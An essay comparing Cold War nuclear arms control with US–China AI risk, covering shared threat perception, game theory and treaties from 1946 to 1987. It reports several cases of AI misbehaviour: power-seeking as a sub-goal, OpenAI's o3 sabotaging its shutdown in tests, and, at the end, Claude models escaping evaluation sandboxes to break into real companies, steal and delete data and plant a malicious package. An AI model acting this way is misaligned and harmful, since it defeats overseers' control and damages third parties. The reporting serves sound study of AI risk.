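# Cold War nuclear danger and AI risk: how they differ as grounds for shared fear and restraint

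## What is shared threat perception, and why compare AI with nuclear weapons?

Threat perception is the judgement that something could seriously harm oneself or one's country. The danger may be an enemy, a weapon, an accident or a disease, and the judgement may greatly overstate or understate it. Rivals share a threat perception when they believe in the same danger, each believes it would suffer too, and each knows the other believes this. Such a belief can lead to restraint, which means holding back, by treaty or by habit, from building, testing, deploying or using something a state could have.

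The standard example of shared threat perception comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union, opposed on nearly everything else, came to fear nuclear war enough to limit some of their own weapons. Many people now ask whether the United States and China could do the same with artificial intelligence. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) traces the popularity of the comparison to the months after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Leading AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the fear of nuclear war led to restraint, and on how far those reasons apply to AI.

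### The two technologies in brief

A nuclear bomb releases energy by splitting atoms of uranium or plutonium. A hydrogen bomb adds the fusion of light atoms and can be hundreds of times stronger. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949. From the late 1950s, missiles could carry a warhead between continents in about half an hour, and both countries put some of theirs where an attacker could not count on hitting them, especially in submarines. That gave each a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker in return. When both sides have this capability, neither can win a nuclear war, a condition called mutual assured destruction. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety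 in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes it as a tense deadlock that made direct war between the superpowers less likely but left them exposed to mistakes and accidents.

Artificial intelligence is a looser category. The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train them on vast amounts of data using many specialised chips, and the same model can write software, draft a contract or help design a protein. Private companies build most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

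People fear three different things from these systems. One is misuse. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve poison, as Klyman and Piliero point out. Some misuse has already happened. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty targets, and roughly four intrusions succeeded.

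Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI scientist who left Google in 2023 to talk about such risks, gives a reason to expect it. In McNamara's summary, AI systems work through sub-goals, and power is a useful sub-goal for almost any task because having more of it makes the task easier.

One country might also gain a decisive lead in AI, so large that its rivals could no longer resist it. It could perhaps do this by building superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

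### Fear of the rival and fear of the war

A decisive lead frightens only the side that lacks it, but each side can imagine falling behind, and the natural response is to build faster. Fear of the weapon itself, or of the war it would bring, gives both sides a reason to build less. Public debate tends to treat these fears as the same, though they encourage opposite policies.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used simple games to work out the difference. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so two states that only want to keep what they have can still end up arming against each other. Suppose each of two states either holds back or builds. The games differ in how state A ranks the four possible outcomes, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

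| Outcome | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A builds, B holds back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A holds back, B builds | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In the Stag Hunt, named after Rousseau's example, hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts but lose the stag if one of them runs after a rabbit. They all prefer joint restraint, but a hunter who doubts the others goes for the rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by building weapons whatever its rival does, at least if the two sides play only once. In both games the worst outcome is to hold back alone, and Jervis thought that fear of this outcome was the strongest driver of the security dilemma. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was mainly about how dangerous this outcome would be. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could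 fall behind for a while and still be safe, while advocates believed that catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

Fear of war affects a different row of the table, the one where both states build. The more a state dreads that outcome, the more reason it has to wait for clear evidence before assuming the worst of the other side. But once both states rank it last, they are playing Chicken, and whichever can convincingly threaten to go ahead and build may force the other to give way. Dread of war can therefore encourage blackmail as well as restraint. In Jervis's analysis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if its rival cheats but a lot if cooperation breaks down altogether, and he thought mutual deterrence came close to this.

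The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work is collected on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, argued that great powers fail to act together against threats to humanity when they fear each other more than the common danger. His cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in 1942–46, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. Three cases, one of them unfinished, are weak evidence for a general rule, but the pattern is easy to find in current writing. Dodge and Hochberg report tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow it, and their essay calls it "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such capability. (By their own note, an AI model largely wrote that part.) They nonetheless advise the United States to go as fast as it can and deny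 China the means to follow, because they expect Beijing to sign any treaty and then cheat.

They could be right about Beijing. Jervis thought that fear of a rival is sometimes justified. British leaders in the 1930s were predisposed to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy was well designed to avoid needless conflict with a Germany whose demands could be satisfied, but it helped to destroy Europe.

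### Five conditions for restraint

The following conditions would have to hold for fear to restrain two rivals. The list combines Jervis's reasoning with the objections that AI specialists raise against the nuclear comparison, and no single author gives all of it.

1. Both sides believe that the harm is real. A government that regards the danger as speculation will give up nothing to avoid it.
2. Each side expects to suffer the harm itself. If only the rival would suffer, the danger is an advantage.
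3. Each side knows that the other believes this. Otherwise a warning looks like a trick to slow a competitor down.
4. Each side can see whether the other is holding back. Without that, the fear of holding back alone returns.
5. Those who agree can make the builders comply. A president's signature is worth little if the people doing the building can ignore it.

Shared threat perception consists of belief, exposure and mutual knowledge. In Jervis's terms, these make it worse for each side if both build, and they make each side more confident that the other will cooperate. Seeing what the other side does makes trusting it less risky, because cheating is discovered early. Jervis added that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later. His account says little about control over the builders. It assumes that states decide about arms, which was reasonable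 for warheads but is doubtful for frontier models.

All five are matters of degree, and a state may hold back without them, for instance because it would rather spend the money at home. They describe how fear could lead a state to hold back when cost alone does not.

### Does the nuclear comparison help?

Many works now draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of them in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept those that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only called for existing law to cover particular military uses of AI.

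The 43 works fall into four problem areas. Some study the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed plans for international control, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that an AI developer cannot count on secrecy to buy time for last-minute safety work. A larger group deals with strategy between hostile powers. In it, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power's ability to attack the other's AI infrastructure would deter both from a bid for dominance. A model by Stafford and colleagues shows how spending on safety can raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Other works look for international institutions and treaties to use as models, especially the IAEA. The newest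 group concerns domestic safety rules, such as the principle in nuclear regulation that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold.

Hatz also lists the differences that these writers repeatedly find. AI is software, whereas bombs need physical material. AI also develops faster and is hard to monitor. Private industry leads its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on. There is no agreement about the danger of AI like the one about nuclear weapons that followed Hiroshima. Most of these differences bear directly on the five conditions. Disagreement about the danger weakens belief in it, poor monitoring hides what the other side is doing, and private builders may not comply. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is included in the review, argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once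 both superpowers were vulnerable, and that a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers have a common idea of what stability would mean.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences. It provides a developed vocabulary for discussing deterrence and stability, and it shows that governments once seriously discussed very radical schemes. The differences also provide cautionary lessons, because if a nuclear policy worked because of something AI lacks, it helps to know that before copying the policy. This seems right, but her selection rules favoured people who had already found something to learn from the nuclear case, so the review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison and weaker evidence that it leads them to correct conclusions.

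Other writers are more critical of the comparison. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, argue that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger from early on, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. They add that uranium and plutonium leave traces that inspectors can detect, while software does not. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, give three other reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses. The second is that a cartel of suppliers cannot withhold any essential ingredient, because chips are smuggled and better algorithms reduce the need for them. The third is that AI's value rises by degrees, whereas a country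 either has the bomb or does not, though they allow that superintelligence might change this. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero also find more differences than similarities. They stress that there is no line between peaceful and harmful AI comparable to enrichment to bomb grade, which separates a weapons programme from a power station. However, they disagree with Horowitz and Kahn about chips, and count the dependence on scarce physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity.

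The claim about early knowledge of the nuclear danger is the weakest of these. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) is a journal article on the history of the bomb. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people disagreed at the time about whether the new weapon threatened humanity's existence. Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. The threat was widely recognized only later, when armies and alliances were already organized around the weapon. So the lack of consensus on AI does not by itself distinguish it from the bomb at a similar stage.

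The other objections are sound, but they count mainly against copying the IAEA or the non-proliferation treaty. Hatz accepts this, as did most of the researchers she read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the report of a roundtable of over 60 specialists, similarly calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". In Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), whether the nuclear model fits depends on the kind of AI. A nuclear-style international structure may suit systems that threaten broad harm, need substantial resources and rely on physical assets that outsiders can monitor, but it would be a poor fit for AI that poses little risk.

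A more troubling objection is that the comparison may do damage. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that governments would cooperate more durably if they treated AI as a set of risks to manage, without the language of threats. Hatz's defence does not really answer this objection, which is about what officials hear rather than what scholars can learn. An official told that AI is the new bomb may well decide that the country must have it first. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable noted that when people in Washington look to nuclear history for a model for AI, they commonly invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to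 build the bomb before Germany could.

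## Did mutual fear restrain the superpowers, and how?

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first important limit on nuclear weapons in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, argues that it is "too simple" to suppose, as people often do, that the shock of the 1945 bombings convinced world leaders that they had to stop such weapons from spreading. The growth of the arsenals supports her view. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives figures of fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. Both sides already knew what the bomb could do, so something else must have changed before they held back. A failed plan in 1946 and agreements in 1963, 1972 and 1987 help to identify what it was.

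### The Baruch Plan of 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, told its members that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. He doubted that fear would be enough to restrain them. "Terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb," he said, arguing that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon before (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

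Baruch wanted an international authority to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and to license and inspect the rest. Cheating would then be easy to recognise, because it would be a violation in itself for anyone else to own or run a dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. An earlier State Department report, the source of much of Baruch's plan, had explained that this would keep any country from being left far behind if the scheme collapsed. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only when the controls were working.

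Baruch's plan called for an early survey of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its secrets before the United States gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could stop partway, keep what it had learned and lose little. Truman's own commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, saw the problem. In a July 1946 letter to Truman, which History Matters (1946) reproduces, he wrote that past arms races had not led to peace. Wallace thought the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its technical progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

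Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb first and destroy all stocks within three months. His proposal made no provision for inspection, as American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes, and Truman refused to "throw away our gun" on such terms. The American government had another reason to keep the bomb. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, it was demobilising quickly and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe. Each government was in effect asking the other to risk being the only one to hold back.

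Soviet leaders were thinking mainly about the United States. In the *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US* (1946), the ambassador warned Moscow that the Truman administration was bent on dominating the world. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, examines the cables Molotov and Stalin exchanged that autumn. In November they decided to call for international inspection after all, because the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving it out. Holloway does not take this to mean that they thought agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up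 and had understood that Truman would not give up his either. What the two leaders knew about each other was therefore a reason to keep building.

Fear of the bomb itself was weaker than Baruch's language suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's effects or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. Most American policymakers were not very worried about an arms race either, because they expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet nuclear test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, still likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

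On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The proposals went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved it. Inspection was perhaps the hardest problem, since any arrangement open enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence.

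Of the five conditions for restraint, only control over the builders clearly held in 1946, because both governments ran their own bomb programmes. Many Americans believed in the danger and said so. But only the United States had the weapon, and Soviet leaders could not easily tell a sincere warning from an attempt to stay ahead. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that a plan that locks in one country's technological advantage will not look fair to its rivals.

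### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

By October 1962 the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but either country could have destroyed cities in the other. That month American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent him a letter, parts of which come close to describing shared threat perception (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev wrote that the Soviet leadership understood perfectly well that if it attacked the United States, "you will respond the same way", and that the Americans would likewise receive whatever they hurled at the Soviet Union. He believed that Kennedy understood this too, and cited their conversation in Vienna the year before.

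Khrushchev was also afraid of losing control of events. He told Kennedy that if war broke out, "it would not be in our power to stop it". He compared the crisis to a knotted rope that would tighten the harder the two of them pulled on its ends, until even the man who had tied the knot could not undo it.

Khrushchev's letter does not prove what he privately felt. He was bargaining, and he insisted that his missiles were purely defensive. A leader in a weak position also has every reason to dwell on how terrible a war would be, because, as in a game of Chicken, describing the crash can make the other side give way. But two days later he agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, a large concession that suggests his fear was more than rhetoric.

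In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, Kennedy (1962) demanded that work on the missile bases stop first, under UN arrangements. In return he would end the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), he closed by warning that a longer crisis would bring "a grave risk to the peace of the world". He also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. A later American memorandum, which the Office of the Historian has published, calls the bargain over Cuba an implicit understanding that was "never formally buttoned down". The memorandum reported no evidence that Soviet missiles had returned, and the United States had not invaded, so the two governments had maintained their restraint by habit, without a treaty or inspectors.

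Formal agreements followed within a year. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It still allowed underground tests and did not limit how many weapons anyone could build.

The Option Space, an essay on whether frightening events lead to international agreements, presents the hotline and the test ban as responses to the Cuban missile crisis and as the basis for later treaties. The connection is easy to believe for the hotline, because messages travelled slowly during the crisis. Khrushchev's letter reached the American embassy at 4.43 p.m., and the embassy's telegram relaying it to Washington is marked 7 p.m. Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, however, and radioactive fallout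 had already made testing unpopular in many countries. The crisis probably made the two leaders readier to sign one.

By 1963 all five conditions held, with one qualification. Instruments outside a country could detect a nuclear explosion in the air, but a small one underground was hard to distinguish from an earthquake without inspectors on site. The two sides could not agree on inspections, so they banned only the tests they could detect without them.

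### Missiles and missile defences in 1972

In May 1972 the two countries agreed to limit the weapons themselves. In SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, they pledged to keep their ballistic missile launchers at existing levels, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race*. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, they gave up almost all defences against each other's long-range missiles.

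Each superpower could make the other less nervous by promising not to defend its own cities against missiles. If one country could shield itself, its rival would want more missiles to be sure that some got through. A shield would also work best against retaliation by the few missiles that had survived a surprise attack. In a crisis, the country with the shield might therefore be tempted to strike first, and its rival, knowing this, might want to strike even sooner.

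Some evidence suggests that Soviet commanders dreaded nuclear war by this time. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials recalled a high command that understood what such a war would do and wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons at "all costs". A 1968 Defence Ministry study had shown that Moscow could not win even if it struck first. However, retired officials may remember their side as wiser than it was.

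American motives are harder to explain by fear. The historian John Maurer, using newly opened archives, argues that a central purpose of the talks for American leaders was to channel the competition towards areas where the United States had the advantage. In his account, President Nixon, the national security adviser Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary Melvin Laird balanced this aim against the wishes of people who wanted cooperation for its own sake. SALT I fits his argument because it left out two areas where the United States led. It did not cover bombers or limit the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had begun to put several warheads on one missile two years earlier, well ahead of the Soviet Union. Maurer's article *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and uses the ABM Treaty to show how one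 government could pursue several of them together.

Nixon and Kissinger also wanted a deal as part of détente, the easing of relations with Moscow. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, suggests that they did not care much about the details. Domestic politics also played a part, because Nixon was bargaining with a missile defence system he might have lost anyway. A Senate attempt to block it in 1969 had failed only on a tied vote. *Arms Control as Wedge Strategy* adds that a state can use arms control deals to divide its adversaries.

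The wish to save money explains less of the superpowers' restraint than one might expect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a hawkish think tank, points out that arms control agreements did not reduce American military spending. The institute has an interest in making arms control look futile, but SALT I supports it on this point. The Nixon administration presented the agreement as good for American security only if the country also went ahead with important new nuclear weapons. Khrushchev had written in his letter to Kennedy that weapons damage the economy when a state accumulates them and destroy people on both sides when it uses them, but the accumulation was still going on a decade later.

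Maurer's evidence rules out the idea that fear led the two sides to put their rivalry aside. It explains why American leaders wanted these particular terms, but it explains less well why the Soviet government, which could also see where the Americans were ahead, was willing to bargain at all. The obvious candidate is a common interest in avoiding war. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, takes a position in between. He argues that the search for a stable nuclear balance cannot by itself account for the talks, and that the superpowers used arms control as one tool for preventing war, directing it at challenges to their joint dominance that might have brought them into conflict. On this account, they still acted from fear of war, but also in their own interest.

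### The INF Treaty of 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new missile that could hit Western Europe. NATO responded by deploying American missiles there from 1983, some of which could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. Many scholars believe that a NATO exercise that November, Able Archer 83, led Soviet leaders to fear an actual attack. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by Miles, treats this as a myth. If he is right, the treaty that followed, unlike the hotline, did not grow out of a scare.

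Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made more difference. He said that security between the two great powers could only be "mutual". The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* contrasts this with Khrushchev, who often portrayed peaceful coexistence as a tool for defeating capitalism, and with Leonid Brezhnev, who had demanded "coequal security" with the United States. Gorbachev halted Soviet underground tests from 1985 to 1987 and accepted American scientists with seismic equipment near Soviet nuclear sites, whereas Stalin had opposed foreign inspectors of any kind. In November 1985 Gorbachev and President Reagan jointly and publicly declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought.

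Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, both superpowers destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each other's inspectors check. They kept their long-range missiles and could still put medium-range ones on ships and aircraft. The treaty covered only a few per cent of their warheads. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2019, as McNamara notes.

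The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Maurer (2018) opens *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* with Reagan and this treaty to argue that arms control can offset an enemy's strengths, and the terms did favour Washington. Economic strain partly explains why Moscow accepted them, although the Soviet Union cannot have saved much by scrapping so small a share of its arsenal. The treaty also removed American missiles that were ten minutes' flight away. A leader who thinks his country is safe only when its rival feels safe also has less use for an advantage in Europe.

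The superpowers could also use talk of a common danger to compete. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) examines the negotiations that produced the START I treaty on long-range weapons in 1991. Both sides appealed to "strategic stability" to justify what they wanted, but they meant different things by it. The article concludes that the treaty adopted the American meaning rather than reconciling the two, and that the United States used it to tip the nuclear balance in its own favour.

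### Did Soviet leaders accept mutual assured destruction?

In the 1970s, both superpowers were still spending billions on more warheads and more accurate missiles, and practising for a war that neither was supposed to be able to win. Under the theory of mutual assured destruction, which Green sets out and then attacks in *The Revolution that Failed*, more weapons should be pointless once both sides have a second-strike capability.

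Brendan Green and Austin Long's "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017) examines how Soviet leaders in the late Cold War saw American counterforce weapons, which are meant to destroy the other side's weapons. A newspaper column reposted by the Public Diplomacy Press and Blog Review (2017) bluntly states their conclusion, which is that mutual assured destruction did not exist. Soviet leaders took American counterforce seriously and were not confident that their own ability to retaliate would last. The interviews with former officials similarly indicate that missile deployments had convinced the Soviet high command that missile fields "were first-strike weapons".

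Green's later book extends the argument to the United States. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* describes him as thinking that the nuclear stalemate was much more fragile than the theory assumes, and that competing made sense because an advantage could strengthen deterrence, reassure allies, strain the rival's resources and give a state leverage in a crisis. The Arms Control Association's *The Revolution That Failed*, a critical review of the book, replies with an episode that Green left out. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world, hoping to frighten Moscow into getting concessions from North Vietnam. According to the reviewer, the alert did not affect the Soviet leaders at all. This suggests that leaders who pursued leverage did not always get it, though one failed bluff cannot show that an advantage was never worth having.

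Western observers at the time sometimes went further than Green and Long. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* said that the Soviet military had never accepted that a superpower nuclear war was unthinkable. The former officials remembered the opposite. Soviet leaders seem to have been sure that a nuclear war at the time would ruin both countries, but unsure whether this would still be true in ten years, after the United States had built better missiles. That would explain part of the disagreement, and also why they signed treaties and went on building weapons.

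Fear could drive build-ups as well as restrain them. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how Soviet modernisation in the 1970s made Americans feel vulnerable, and how the United States responded with a massive build-up of its own. Fear also encouraged caution, both in the accident-prevention agreements of 1971–1987 and after the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986.

The political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) offered a way to describe this mixture in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*. He used "learning" for the change in the two sides' beliefs, and "regimes" for the sets of rules that constrained them on particular issues. He looked at five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the kind of forces that deterrence requires. The two sides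 learned more in some areas than in others. What they had learned affected the rules they could make, and the rules affected what they learned next. Scientists passed some of the knowledge between the two sides at meetings. Nye's account fits the evidence better than the idea that both governments came to understand the bomb at a single moment, because they agreed on what the weapons would do to them long before they agreed, if they ever did, on how many were enough.

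### Which features came before restraint?

The table shows how far each of the five conditions held in the four episodes.

| Condition | 1946 | 1963 | 1972 | 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both believe the harm is real | Doubtful in Moscow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each expects to suffer it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each knows the other believes this | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Each can see whether the other holds back | No | Except for tests underground | Launchers, but not the warheads on them | Yes, with inspectors |
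| Those who agree control the builders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Exposure to nuclear attack on both sides most likely came first. It was missing in 1946 and present every time the two countries reached agreement. Their arsenals did not have to be equal, since the United States was far ahead when they agreed to the test ban in 1963. Rough equality seems to have mattered later, when they froze their missiles. Each side also learned early that the other was afraid, as Khrushchev wrote his letter ten months before the test ban.

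How far restraint went depended more on whether each side could see what the other was doing than on fear. The agreements of 1963 and 1972 limited roughly what could be observed from outside, and a treaty as thorough as the one of 1987 was not possible until a Soviet leader was willing to let inspectors in.

Restraint did not require good relations between the superpowers. Good relations helped in 1972, but the hotline and the test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War. Restraint did not depend on saving money either, since the treaties saved little. The two sides also did not have to agree that mutual destruction was permanent, or to stop looking for an advantage.

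States controlled the builders in all four episodes, including the one in which restraint failed, so state control was clearly not enough. It is impossible to say whether the superpowers could have restrained themselves without it, because they never had to try.

Four episodes cannot settle whether mutual fear restrained the superpowers, particularly when both sides were exposed to nuclear attack in all but one. In that one, Stalin might have refused a deal however frightened he was. Mutual exposure also did not produce agreement by itself. Each superpower could strike the other's cities by the late 1950s, but they signed nothing that limited their weapons until after the Cuban crisis.

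## Can rivals share a fear of a disaster that has not happened?

By the time of the Cuban missile crisis, officials in Washington and Moscow knew that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, because the United States had already destroyed two. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and people who hope for shared restraint disagree about whether rivals can share a fear of AI without one.

### What Hiroshima and the later tests proved

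The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the one that hit Nagasaki three days later about 21,000. Estimates of deaths by the end of that year range from 70,000 to 140,000 in Hiroshima and from 40,000 to 70,000 in Nagasaki. Even the lowest estimates show that a single bomb could kill tens of thousands of people.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (millions of tonnes of TNT), but a form of lithium they had assumed would do nothing added to the explosion. The yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands more than 100 kilometres away and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the announced danger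 zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

The evidence of what nuclear weapons could do was hard to dispute. A single bomb had destroyed most of a city within minutes, so there was no other cause to argue about. Doctors and reporters could visit the ruins. Fallout from nuclear tests drifted across borders, where other countries could measure it without permission. Only the slower effects left much room for denial, and General Groves at first dismissed reports of radiation sickness in Hiroshima as propaganda.

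None of this made Stalin more reluctant to build a bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he began a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, expanding a small project dating from 1943. In July 1946, while diplomats were arguing over the Baruch Plan, Soviet observers watched the first American tests at Bikini, and their government's position did not change. Hiroshima had shown how much damage the bomb could do, and this gave a government without one a reason to get it.

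*AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)*, a post on an internet forum, argues that the Cold War would have been more likely to turn into a nuclear war if nobody had ever seen a city destroyed. The writer admits to not having researched the question. Hiroshima may plausibly have discouraged the rivals from using the bomb, but it did not stop them from building it. Soviet leaders came to speak of the danger differently. Eleven days after the Bravo test, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation, though Khrushchev and other rivals in the leadership soon made him take it back. By then American bombers could reach Soviet cities, and the ruins of Hiroshima probably meant more to Soviet leaders once they could imagine Moscow in the same state.

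### The AI break-ins of 2026

AI has done nothing comparable. The nearest thing to a public demonstration of loss of control is a series of cases in which models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents. In each, a Claude model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to find secret information on a fictional company's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped after concluding in its written reasoning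 that the target was real.

The fourth case worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped program in the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security removed it. One of those systems, at a security company, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a case of its own on 21 July, according to the company's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and the two victims it had reached by then had detected nothing. The search missed the Opus 4.6 case, which Anthropic found in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

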